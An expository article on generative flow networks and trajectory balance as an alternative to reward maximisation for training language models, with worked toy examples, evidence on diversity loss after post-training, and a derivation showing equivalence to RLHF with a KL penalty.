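# Generative flow networks as an alternative to reward maximisation for language models

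## What does it mean to sample in proportion to reward, and why want it?

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) is a machine-learning model that builds an object step by step and learns to produce each possible object with probability proportional to a positive score, called a reward. If one object scores twice as high as another, a well-trained GFlowNet produces it twice as often. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced GFlowNets as a way to design drug molecules. Researchers have since applied them to large language models as an alternative to reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust a model so that its outputs score as high as possible. GFlowNets are attractive because they encourage variety. Training a model only to maximise its score does nothing to preserve a second good answer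 once the model has found a first, and language models do become more repetitive during the training that turns them into assistants. Researchers disagree about how much of that repetition comes from reward maximisation itself.

### Language models, rewards and RLHF

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats until it draws a stop symbol. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

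π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

In reinforcement learning, such a rule for choosing is called a *policy*, hence the letter π. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the finished response as the trajectory.

The usual way to shape this policy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) divides into three stages. Developers first train the model to imitate demonstrations of good behaviour (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They then collect human judgements on pairs of responses and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is a copy of the language model with an extra output, the scalar reward r(x,y), a single number that should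 be higher for the response people preferred. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the average reward of its responses. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, the reward can come from that verifier instead, often as 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

The two standard algorithms for the last stage are proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO samples responses, compares the reward of each with a learned estimate of the expected reward, and makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses more probable, in small steps. Instead of using a learned estimate, GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, called a rollout group, and scores each against the others. In *FlowRL*, which presents a GFlowNet-style method for reasoning models, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues class both algorithms as reward-maximising.

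Left to itself, a policy can drift into text that pleases the reward model and nobody else. RLHF therefore usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model π_ref. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The KL divergence averages, over the policy's own responses, how far the policy's log-probability exceeds the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model rarely generates. The full objective is the average reward minus (1/β) times this divergence, so a smaller β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Kirk and colleagues set 1/β to 0.05, so β is 20.

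### Two goals on four strings

Suppose a model can write only four responses, aa, ab, ba and bb, and a target weight R gives them the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. A maximiser always outputs bb. A proportional sampler outputs each response with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, Z = 10. This sum, called the partition function, is easy to compute here but infeasible to compute directly for real text, because there are too many possible responses to list.

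| String | Weight R | Maximiser | Sampler with weight R | Sampler with weight R⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| ab | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.045 |
| ba | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.229 |
| bb | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.723 |

The sampler's outputs are more varied than the maximiser's, but their average weight is lower (3 against 4), and one in ten is the worst string available. If the sampler instead uses the fourth power of the weights, as in the last column of the table, it produces bb far more often and its average weight (on the original scale) rises to about 3.7, though ba still makes up more than a fifth of its outputs. With ever higher powers, it approaches the maximiser.

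The same example explains the name "flow network". If ten units of water enter at the empty string, three must flow towards strings that begin with a, since aa and ab together weigh 3, and seven towards strings that begin with b. From b, three units flow to ba and four to bb. A policy that chooses each letter in proportion to the flow writes b first with probability 7/10 and then a second b with probability 4/7, so it produces bb with the required probability of 0.4.

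The difference between the goals is clearer when two strings have equal reward. Let ba and bb both weigh 4. A maximiser may write either one or any mixture of the two, and its objective doesn't favour a mixture over always writing bb. The sampler has to give the two strings equal probability. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this by asking the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J for a random integer between 0 and 100. Its answers were far from uniform. PPO, with equal reward for every valid integer, taught the model to write valid integers but left the skew in place, because moving probability from one valid integer to another doesn't change the expected reward. With a GFlowNet objective, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001. Supervised training on uniformly drawn integers would also have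 worked, as Hu and colleagues point out, but for most tasks no one has samples from the desired distribution to train on.

### Proportional to which reward?

"Proportional to reward" invites a misreading. The quantity in question is the positive weight R, and it is seldom the scalar reward r that a reward model or verifier gives. Scalar rewards can be negative, and a probability cannot. Even where they are all positive, their zero point is often arbitrary: add 100 to every score of a reward model and its rankings stay as they were, yet a sampler that used those scores directly as weights would become almost indifferent between good responses and bad. For language models the usual choice is

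R(x,y) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(β · r(x,y))

The exponential is always positive, and a constant added to every reward now cancels when one divides by Z. The resulting distribution is the reward-tilted target: the reference model's own distribution, tilted towards high reward. (RLHF with a KL penalty has the same target, which complicates any simple contrast between the two methods.)

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the reward affects sampling. Take two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1. The odds of sampling the second rather than the first are e^β to 1. With β = 0 the odds are even and the reward has no effect. With β = 1 they are 2.7 to 1, with β = 5 about 148 to 1, and with β = 10 about 22,000 to 1. With a high β, a proportional sampler can therefore produce wrong answers almost as rarely as a maximiser.

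The factor π_ref matters as much as β does. If the reference model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts and only correct solutions earn the reward of 1, the tilted target contains 60% correct solutions at β = 5 and 99.6% at β = 10. But if the reference model writes one correct solution nine times as often as another, the target keeps that nine-to-one ratio at every β, since both earn the same reward. Sampling in proportion to R therefore preserves whatever variety the reference model has among equally good answers, but does not make those answers equally likely.

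### Molecules and an imperfect test

In the drug-discovery problem that motivated Bengio and colleagues, laboratories can test large batches of candidate molecules, but only in a few rounds, so a fast computer model scores the candidates first. The score is a stand-in for a better test. For example, a simulation of how a molecule docks with a protein stands in for tests on cells, which in turn stand in for clinical trials. If the score is wrong about the top-scoring molecule, a batch of near-copies of it wastes the round. Spreading the batch over many high-scoring structures reduces this risk.

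In their main experiment, Bengio and colleagues assembled molecules from building blocks, with up to 10¹⁶ possible states, and scored them with a neural network that predicted binding to one target protein. Each method could train on up to a million molecules. Among the top 1,000 molecules, the average Tanimoto similarity between pairs (an overlap measure that reaches 1 for identical chemical fingerprints) was 0.44 for the GFlowNet, 0.62 for PPO and 0.59 for MARS, a method that searches by repeated random edits. The GFlowNet found more than 1,500 distinct core structures that scored above 8 on a scale that ran roughly to 10, while MARS found fewer than 100. In a second experiment, they simulated several rounds of testing, using docking software to score the molecules, and the GFlowNet's candidates were consistently better and more varied than those of MARS. PPO failed to train stably there,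 so that experiment doesn't compare the GFlowNet with reward maximisation. Both experiments relied on computed scores, and no laboratory tested any of the molecules.

Much of the original mathematics dealt with a problem that ordinary text does not have. A chemist can assemble the same molecule in many different orders, and a sampler that treats each order as a separate outcome will overproduce the molecules with the most orders. The flow equations correct for this. A model that writes from left to right can produce a given string of tokens in only one way, so the flow network is a tree, as with the four strings above. The goal of sampling in proportion to reward still applies to language models, as do training losses, such as trajectory balance, that move a policy towards it.

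### Do language models lose their variety?

An assistant asked for several stories often writes much the same one each time. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a request for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member, which repeatedly produced stories about a Dr. Amelia and an ailing or elderly relative. This problem is called mode collapse, and it occurs when a policy concentrates on a few kinds of response even though others are equally good.

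In an early controlled comparison, Kirk and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with SFT alone and with RLHF on top, and drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. One of their diversity measures counts distinct sequences of one to five words, corrected for length. Another turns each summary into a vector that represents its meaning and takes the average distance between the vectors. In a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, adding RLHF lowered the word-level score from 0.79 to 0.07 and the meaning-level score from 0.45 to 0.06, so the 16 summaries of a post were nearly the same. RLHF also reduced diversity in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, where GPT-4 judged the RLHF summaries better than the SFT ones.

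In the same study, however, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity between models that follow general instructions, perhaps because their measures suit short texts and those responses were long. They also tried KL coefficients from 0.01 to 1.0, expecting a heavier penalty to keep the policy near the varied SFT model, but diversity fell instead. A heavy enough penalty should return the SFT model, so the drop more likely comes from how PPO optimises the objective than from the objective itself, though the study did not isolate the cause.

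Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, could look inside the process, because the developers of the open model family Olmo 3 release a copy of the model after each stage of training. They followed 13 such copies, all with 7 billion parameters, over 15 tasks, with 16 responses per prompt. The "Think" line learned from some 2.3 million reasoning traces by two teacher models. The "Instruct" line continued from the first Think stage with data from a wider set of sources. Both then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model, and a final stage of reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO and no KL penalty. A third line, "RL-Zero", applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Average distance in meaning between responses was 0.32 for the base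 model, 0.12 for the finished Think model and 0.11 for Instruct. The changes by stage, in per cent of the base model's diversity, were these:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Most of the loss of diversity came before reinforcement learning began. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its diversity but was less reliable. Its variants solved 50 to 61% of the school-level problems in the GSM8K test on a single attempt, while Think solved 93%. In some cases, reinforcement learning also reduced diversity much more than the averages suggest. On GSM8K, it lowered the Instruct line's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

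Some of the lost diversity is harmless, because it consists of varied mistakes that the model no longer makes. Karouzos and colleagues excluded this effect by measuring diversity among correct responses only. Less than 10% of the decline remained on the programming test HumanEval, compared with 57 to 64% in mathematics and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. This narrowing makes it less useful to sample several answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points, but Think's by only 0.4.

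Studies also disagree about which kind of variety is lost. Shypula and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, report that preference tuning reduces variety of form but preserves variety of content. Karouzos and colleagues instead found that wording stayed as varied or became richer while content became more similar. Kirk and colleagues found that both kinds of variety declined in the summaries they studied. The results evidently depend a good deal on the choice of measure and on whether bad responses are counted.

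The breakdown by stage in this evidence complicates the case for GFlowNets. A GFlowNet usually replaces the reinforcement-learning stage, and its target contains π_ref as a factor. If supervised fine-tuning has already reduced the reference model to one or two ways of answering, even a perfect proportional sampler will reproduce that narrowness.

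## How does trajectory balance train such a sampler?

Computing the target weight R of a single response takes one pass through the reference model and one score. The partition function Z is impractical to compute, so a method for training a proportional sampler can use only the weights. Trajectory balance turns proportionality into an equation that each response must satisfy on its own, so a computer can check one response without listing the others. The equation comes from the water-flow picture, and two older training losses based on the same picture help explain its form.

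### Flow and local balance

For the four strings with weights 1 to 4, the states are the empty string, a, b and the four finished strings, and each action appends a letter. A trajectory is the series of states from the empty object to a finished one. A flow assigns a non-negative amount to every action. The flow into each intermediate state must equal the flow out of it, and the flow into each finished object x must equal R(x).

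In the example, these rules fix the flows at 3 through a and 7 through b. The policy then picks each action in proportion to its flow:

P_F(s′|s) = F(s→s′) / F(s)

Here F(s) is the total flow through state s, and the subscript F in P_F stands for "forward". For bb, the product of the two probabilities is 7/10 · 4/7, and the sevens cancel. The same cancellation happens for a string of any length, because the flow through each intermediate state appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. Bengio and colleagues proved that in general, even when an object can be reached by several routes, the policy visits any state s with probability F(s)/Z, so it finishes at x with probability R(x)/Z.

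A neural network has to learn the correct flows. The flow-matching loss of Bengio and colleagues is the squared difference between the logarithms of inflow and outflow at each state. They used logarithms because flows near the start can be exponentially larger than flows near the end and would otherwise dominate the loss.

*GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) introduced an alternative, detailed balance, which looks at a single action:

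F(s) · P_F(s′|s) = F(s′) · P_B(s|s′)

The backward policy P_B gives the probability that the route to s′ came through s. The network now estimates the forward policy, the backward policy, and the flow through each state, and the loss is again a squared difference of logarithms. If either loss is zero everywhere, the forward policy samples in proportion to R.

Both losses are local, which makes training slow. Suppose that the network starts with a uniform policy and estimates a flow of 10 through the empty string and 5 each through a and b. The step from the empty string to b shows no error, since 10 · 0.5 = 5. The step from b to bb does, since 5 · 0.5 = 2.5 and the weight of bb is 4. An update there raises the probability of the second b and the estimated flow through b. The first step shows an error only after that estimate has risen, and the policy then begins to favour b as the first letter.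 In a text of a thousand tokens, the effect of the reward would have to pass back through a thousand such steps. According to *GFlowNet Foundations*, both local losses need many updates to do this, especially on long trajectories.

### Balance along a whole trajectory

Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, got rid of the intermediate flows. If one writes the detailed-balance equation for every step of a trajectory and multiplies the equations together, each intermediate F(s) appears on both sides and cancels. Only the flow at the start, Z, and the flow at the end, R(x), remain:

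Z · ∏ P_F(sₜ|sₜ₋₁) = R(x) · ∏ P_B(sₜ₋₁|sₜ)

The trajectory-balance loss takes logarithms, subtracts the right side from the left and squares the result:

L = ( log Z + Σ log P_F − log R(x) − Σ log P_B )²

The expression inside the brackets is the residual. A single sampled trajectory is enough to compute it, and every choice along the trajectory receives a training signal at once.

If the loss is zero on every trajectory, the sampler produces each finished object x with probability proportional to its weight R(x). This follows from adding up the trajectory equation over all the routes that lead to x. On the left side, the forward products add up to π(x), the total probability of producing x, which gives Z · π(x). On the right side, R(x) is the same for every route, and the backward products add up to 1 because every backward walk from x follows one of these routes. So Z · π(x) = R(x). Since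 the probabilities of all objects total 1, adding up this equation over all objects shows that Z must equal the sum of all the weights. Training can therefore start from a wrong estimate of Z, because the loss cannot reach zero on every trajectory until the estimate is right.

The backward policy matters when an object can be built by more than one route. If the order of the letters doesn't count, as with a molecule assembled from parts, ab and ba are one object of weight 5. Without a backward policy, minimising the loss would put 5 units of flow along each of the two routes. The total flow would then be 15, and the sampler would produce the mixed object two times in three instead of one time in two. A backward policy of ½ for each route splits the 5 units into 2.5 and 2.5. A backward policy of 2/5 and 3/5 splits them into 2 and 3, which brings back the flows of 3 and 7 through a and b. Both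 choices produce the three objects with the right probabilities. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) notes that for any fixed backward policy, exactly one forward policy minimises the loss.

The guarantee requires every weight to be positive, because the loss contains log R. It also requires that training can draw every trajectory. A policy that always writes bb, paired with an estimate of Z = 4, has a residual of log 4 + log 1 − log 4 = 0 on everything it produces. Its loss on the other three strings is infinite, but training on its own output would never sample them. A language model's probabilities never reach zero, so a long enough run would eventually draw the missing strings, but in practice a collapsed policy can appear to satisfy trajectory balance for a long time.

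### Text has only one route

Since left-to-right writing offers only one route to each string, every backward probability is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the loss for a response y to a prompt x shrinks to

L = ( log Z(x) + log π(y|x) − log R(x,y) )²

With the usual weight for language models, R = π_ref · exp(βr), the residual becomes

log Z(x) + log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] − β · r(x,y)

So the policy should raise or lower the probability of each response, relative to the reference model, by a factor that depends only on its reward. In the earlier example, the reference model solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, a correct solution has a reward of 1, and β = 5. Z is then 0.99 + 0.01 · e⁵, or about 2.47, and log Z is about 0.91. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so a wrong solution has a residual of 0.91 and a correct one has a residual of 0.91 − 5 = −4.09.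 To reach balance, the policy must multiply the probability of each correct solution by e^4.09, or about 60, which raises the share of correct solutions from 1% to 60%.

The trained sampler produces whole token sequences, not answers, in proportion to their weight. If a model can word one answer in a hundred ways and another in only one, and all these texts have the same weight, a perfectly trained sampler gives the first answer a hundred times as often. In molecule generation, the backward policy corrects for the different ways of building the same molecule, but it cannot correct for different wordings of an answer, because each wording is a separate object.

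To see how the loss changes a policy, suppose the policy gives each of the four strings probability 0.25 and log Z has its true value, log 10 = 2.30.

| String | Current probability | Target probability | Residual | Effect of an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.92 | strongly down |
| ab | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.22 | slightly down |
| ba | 0.25 | 0.3 | −0.18 | slightly up |
| bb | 0.25 | 0.4 | −0.47 | up |

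With the true Z, the residual is the logarithm of the ratio of the current probability to the target probability. For aa, the ratio is 2.5 and the residual is 0.92. A positive residual means the policy produces the string too often, and a gradient step lowers the string's log-probability by an amount proportional to the residual. A negative residual raises it. The direction of the update depends on the string's current share of the output relative to its weight, not on the weight alone. An update lowers the probability of ab only because its current share is too large for its weight.

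The policy cannot adjust the probabilities of the four strings separately, since it learns only three choices: the first letter, the second letter after a, and the second letter after b. Both strings that begin with a have positive residuals and both that begin with b have negative ones, so the average update makes b more likely as the first letter. After b, the updates from ba and bb oppose each other, because the probabilities of the two letters must add up to 1. The update from bb is stronger, so b becomes more likely after b. The probability of writing a after b has to fall from 0.50 to 0.43, even though the string ba must become more frequent.

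### Three ways to handle the unknown Z

The residual depends on log Z, which is unknown for real text. The most direct remedy is to train log Z as an extra parameter. Whitammer and colleagues did this and found that it helps to give log Z a learning rate two to a hundred times that of the policy, depending on the task. Because the loss is quadratic in log Z, its updates amount to keeping a moving average of log R − log π (plus the backward term, where there is one).

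When there is only one task, Z is a single number. A language model has a different Z for each prompt, because a hard problem has much less total reward than an easy one. In FlowRL, Zhu and colleagues therefore train a small three-layer network alongside the policy to estimate log Z from the language model's internal representation of the prompt.

A poor estimate can reverse the direction of an update, as Zhang, Rainone and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets*, showed. If the policy produces an object too often, but the network underestimates log Z by more than the true residual, the computed residual turns negative and the update makes the object more frequent still. An overestimate does the same harm to objects that the policy produces too rarely. For the uniform policy on the four strings, different values of log Z give these residuals:

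| String | True value, 2.30 | Too low, 0 | Too high, 3 | Group mean, 2.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.92 | −1.39 | 1.61 | 0.79 |
| ab | 0.22 | −2.08 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| ba | −0.18 | −2.48 | 0.52 | −0.30 |
| bb | −0.47 | −2.77 | 0.23 | −0.59 |

With log Z = 0, the loss pushes up the probability of all four strings, including aa, which the policy already generates two and a half times as often as it should. The loss pushes all four probabilities down when log Z = 3.

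The damage is smaller than these signs suggest if training draws many responses from the current policy. Because the policy's probabilities add up to 1, an equal push on every sampled response then cancels out on average, leaving only the effect of the differences between the residuals. In a small batch the push cancels only partly, and the remainder adds noise. It also does not cancel when the responses come from another source.

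Another approach removes log Z from the loss. When the policy matches the target, log R − log π equals log Z for every response, so one can draw several responses to the same prompt and minimise the variance of log R − log π across them. Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020), in *VarGrad*, developed such a loss for the general statistical problem of approximating a distribution whose normalising constant is unknown. The constant is the same for every sample, so it does not affect the variance. They showed that the loss is zero only when the approximation equals the target, provided that the samples come from a distribution that covers all the possibilities.

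Zhang and colleagues brought the idea to GFlowNets. Their sampler assigned the operations of a computer program to processors. Log Z could be in the tens for one program and in the thousands for another, which made it hard for a network to predict. They compared the variance loss with trajectory balance and a learned log Z on real programs. With the variance loss, the sampled schedules began to improve earlier in training and ended up running much faster. The comparison favours the variance loss when Z differs enormously between tasks, but Z may differ less between prompts to a language model.

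The remaining option keeps the trajectory-balance loss but replaces log Z with the average of log R − log π over a group of rollouts for the same prompt. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the group that GRPO-style training already samples for each prompt, so the estimate needs no additional network. It treats the average as a constant when computing the gradient.

This option is closely related to the variance loss. In the table above, the average squared residual is 0.286 with the true log Z and 0.271 with the group mean. The group mean gives the smallest average of any value of log Z, and this minimum is the variance of log R − log π. The gradients also match. Differentiating the variance produces an extra term for the change in the mean, but that term is zero because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Even so, Liu and colleagues report that the variance loss barely improved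 on the starting model in their experiments, while their own method did much better. On a fresh group with the same scaling of log-probabilities, the two losses would produce the same update, so the difference must come from other parts of the training recipe, such as the treatment of long responses, extreme residuals and responses left over from an earlier version of the policy.

### Why the group mean falls short of log Z

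Under the uniform policy, the four values of log R − log π are 1.39, 2.08, 2.48 and 2.77. Their mean is 2.18, while the true log Z is 2.30. More samples would not remove this difference, because the mean already includes every string at its correct frequency.

The gap follows from the definition of the target probability, R/Z. Taking logarithms gives log R = log Z + log(target), and averaging log R − log π over the policy's own responses gives

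average of (log R − log π) = log Z − KL(π ‖ target)

The last term is the reverse KL divergence, which compares the policy with the target instead of the reference model. In the example it is the mean of the residuals in the first table, (0.92 + 0.22 − 0.18 − 0.47)/4 = 0.12, which is the difference between 2.30 and 2.18. Richter and colleagues use the same identity, which is standard in statistics, where the left side is called the "evidence lower bound". Because a KL divergence is never negative, the group mean underestimates log Z on average. The shortfall shrinks as the policy approaches the target and is zero when the two match.

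Averaging R/π instead of its logarithm would give Z without this bias. For the four strings, the ratios are 4, 8, 12 and 16, and their mean is 10. In long texts, however, a few enormous ratios can dominate the average, and a group of eight or sixteen responses will usually not include them.

For responses from the current policy, the shortfall does little harm because it shifts every residual by the same amount, and equal shifts cancel on average. Group size is a more practical limitation. If a group contains only aa and ab, the mean of log R − log π is 1.73 and the residuals are 0.35 and −0.35. The update moves probability from aa to ab, which is correct for the second letter. But the pushes on the first letter cancel, so this group provides no training signal for whether to start with a or b. If all the responses in a group are identical, every residual is zero, whatever the reward.

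### One residual for a whole sequence

With trajectory balance, the reward no longer has to spread slowly backward through the response, but it becomes harder to work out which choices deserve credit for the result. This is the problem of credit assignment. Each response has one residual, and the update applies it to every token. Suppose that training draws only ba, with a residual of −0.18. The update correctly makes b more likely as the first letter, but it also makes a more likely after b, when that probability needs to fall from 0.50 to 0.43. Other samples will correct the mistake in time, so it is noise rather than a lasting bias, but there is far more of this noise in a response of a thousand tokens than in one of two.

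Whitammer and colleagues found that the faster spread of the reward outweighed the noise. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to write strings of 120 bits in steps of one to ten bits. The reward depended on how close a string came to one of 60 hidden patterns. At every step size, the sampler's probabilities followed the rewards more closely with trajectory balance than with flow matching. Flow matching improved when longer steps shortened the trajectories, as expected if it assigns credit slowly. They also trained samplers to write peptides, short chains of amino acids, that a classifier would judge likely to kill microbes. Among the 100 best of 2,048 samples, the average score was 0.85 with trajectory balance and 0.78 with flow matching. The average number of edits between two peptides, a measure of diversity, was 18.4 with trajectory balance and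 12.6 with flow matching.

Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability*, looked for a compromise between the local losses and trajectory balance. Their subtrajectory balance applies the same equation to any stretch of a trajectory, from a state s_m to a later state s_n:

F(s_m) · ∏ P_F = F(s_n) · ∏ P_B

A stretch of one step gives detailed balance, and a stretch that covers the whole trajectory gives trajectory balance. The loss combines all stretches, weighting each stretch of k steps in proportion to λᵏ. The weight shifts entirely to single steps as λ approaches zero and to the whole trajectory as λ grows without limit. For the string bb with λ = 0.9, each of the two single steps receives 34.5% of the weight and the full string receives 31%.

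The network again has to learn the intermediate flows, but these flows separate good choices from bad ones. For the string ba, suppose the network has learned the correct flow of 7 through b. The step from the empty string to b then has a residual of log(10 · 0.5 / 7) = −0.34, and the step from b to ba has a residual of log(7 · 0.5 / 3) = 0.15. They sum to the whole string's residual of −0.18. The policy now learns to write b first more often and to write a after b less often, which are both correct changes. If the network still puts the flow through b at 5, the single-step residuals are 0 and −0.18, and the policy wrongly learns to write a after b more often. Subtrajectory balance thus reduces noise but adds bias while the flow estimates are poor.

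Madan and colleagues measured this trade-off on a toy problem in which a sampler moves across an 8 × 8 grid with high rewards near the corners. They compared gradients from batches of 64 trajectories with gradients from batches of 1,024. Detailed balance gave the most consistent gradients and trajectory balance the least. In the middle of training, the small-batch gradient of subtrajectory balance approximated the large-batch gradient of trajectory balance better than trajectory balance's own small-batch gradient did. When they lowered the reward between the corners to 0.0001, trajectory balance failed to find all the high-reward regions on grids larger than 8 × 8, while subtrajectory balance still performed well.

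The gains were uneven on longer sequences. For proteins of 237 amino acids, with a reward model that predicted fluorescence, Madan and colleagues report an average score among the top 100 of 1.18 with subtrajectory balance and 0.76 with trajectory balance, at equal diversity. On the peptide task, the scores were 0.96 and 0.90. Whitammer and colleagues had reported 0.85 for trajectory balance on the peptide task, using the same metrics and network design, so differences in tuning may matter almost as much there as the choice of loss. All these results come from three runs each and use computed rewards.

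*Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* proposes another remedy, guided trajectory balance, which steers flow towards routes that pass through substructures shared by many good objects. The method chooses among the routes to an object, so it cannot help with text, where each sequence has only one route.

Subtrajectory balance does carry over to text. A separate network could estimate the flow through each unfinished text, but Hu and colleagues avoided the need for one. Their model may stop after any token, so part of the flow through an unfinished text s goes directly to the stop symbol, and this part must equal the weight of the text as it stands:

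F(s) · π(stop|s) = R(s, stop)

Dividing the weight of a response that ends at s by the probability of stopping there gives F(s). Substituting this into the subtrajectory equation removes both the intermediate flows and Z, but the method then needs a meaningful weight for every shortened version of a response. Hu and colleagues had such weights because their rewards were probabilities, which a language model can compute wherever the text breaks off. A verifier that checks final answers gives nearly every unfinished solution the same score, so the intermediate weights would carry little information about progress. Zhu and colleagues, whose responses run to about 8,000 tokens, and Liu and colleagues both train on a single residual for the whole response.

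## How does this differ from RLHF with a KL penalty?

RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, and the penalty changes which policy is best. Advocates of GFlowNets for language models usually say that reinforcement learning maximises reward, while a GFlowNet matches a distribution. This is correct when the objective is the average reward alone, which is how Liu and colleagues write it for PPO and GRPO. Zhu and colleagues include the KL penalty when they write out GRPO, yet still class the algorithm as reward-maximising.

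### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let E_π[…] stand for an average over the policy's own responses. The RLHF objective is then

J(π) = E_π[r] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Multiplying by β and writing out the KL divergence as an average gives

β · J(π) = E_π[ β·r + log π_ref − log π ]

The first two terms inside the brackets add up to log R, so this is the average of log R − log π, the quantity that a group mean estimates. By the identity given earlier for that average,

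β · J(π) = log Z − KL(π ‖ target)

The policy does not affect log Z, and the divergence is zero only when the policy equals the target. The best policy under RLHF with a KL penalty is therefore the reward-tilted target, the same distribution at which the trajectory-balance loss reaches zero. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) lists the conditions for this identity, which are that Z is positive and finite and that the averages and divergences are finite. In practice, bounded rewards and a cap on response length are enough to satisfy them.

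The earlier example of a hard problem shows that a pure maximiser does not score best under the penalised objective. In that example, the reference model solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, a correct solution gets a reward of 1, and β = 5.

| Policy | Average reward | KL from reference | J | KL to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Reward-tilted target | 0.60 | 2.09 | 0.18 | 0 |
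| Always correct | 1 | 4.61 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

The policy that always answers correctly has the highest reward, but it scores less than half as much on J as the target does, because it has moved too far from the reference model. (It picks among correct solutions as the reference model does, so its divergence is as small as possible for a perfect record.)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) concluded in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the name "reinforcement learning" misdescribes RLHF. In their reading, the reference model is a prior belief about what text to write, the reward is the evidence, and the target is the updated belief. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, the target is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. RLHF approximates this target by minimising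 a KL divergence, a standard technique called variational inference. The mathematics is older than its use with language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) traces it to research on control as inference.

Korbak and colleagues also separate choosing a target from approximating it, and a developer can fail at either. With the usual weight, a GFlowNet and RLHF with a KL penalty have the same target, so they can differ only in how they approximate it.

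### The same update, twice as large

For responses drawn from the current policy, known as on-policy training, the approximation turns out to be the same as well. Write δ for the residual of trajectory balance:

δ = log Z + log π − log R

The reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ target), is the average of δ over the policy's responses. A small change in the network's parameters affects this average in two ways. It changes how often the policy produces each response, which contributes E_π[δ · ∇log π], where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. It also changes the log π inside δ, which contributes E_π[∇log π]. This second contribution is zero:

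E_π[∇log π] = Σ π · ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their total cannot change. That leaves

∇KL(π ‖ target) = E_π[δ · ∇log π]

Trajectory balance samples responses, holds them fixed and differentiates δ². Each response contributes 2δ · ∇log π, and the average over the policy's responses is 2 · E_π[δ · ∇log π], exactly twice the gradient of the reverse KL divergence. Zhu and colleagues prove this as the first proposition of *FlowRL*. By the identity for J, lowering this divergence also raises the RLHF objective, so the average trajectory-balance step points in the same direction as an RLHF step with the same β. The steps differ only in size, which can be corrected by adjusting the learning rate.

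The proof depends on holding the sample fixed. If training also differentiated the sampling probabilities, the gradient would gain a term E_π[δ² · ∇log π], which would push the policy away from any response with a large residual, including a good response that it samples too rarely.

This zero average is also the reason why an error in log Z cancels out on-policy: a constant c added to every residual changes the average gradient by c · E_π[∇log π], which is nothing. Suppose that the hard problem has one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of writing a correct solution. At the start, ∇log π is 0.99 for a correct solution and −0.01 for a wrong one. With the true log Z of 0.91, the average of δ · ∇log π is

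0.01 · (−4.09) · 0.99 + 0.99 · 0.91 · (−0.01) = −0.0495

With log Z = 0 the residuals become −5 and 0, and with log Z = 10 they become 5 and 10. The average stays at −0.0495 in both cases, and the training step makes correct solutions more likely by the same amount. In reinforcement learning, such a constant is called a *baseline*. It can make the updates less noisy but cannot change their average direction. GRPO's group average is also a baseline.

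An experiment by Liu and colleagues fits this account. They replaced the network that estimates log Z in *FlowRL*'s recipe with random numbers with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Average accuracy was 36.19% with the random numbers and 35.61% with the trained network. They conclude that the network had learned nothing useful, since it starts from scratch and gets only a few hundred updates. But on-policy, even a perfect estimate of log Z could only have reduced noise. The method matches a distribution because of the term log π − log π_ref, which is also in RLHF's KL penalty. This term lowers the incentive to repeat a response as the response becomes more common.

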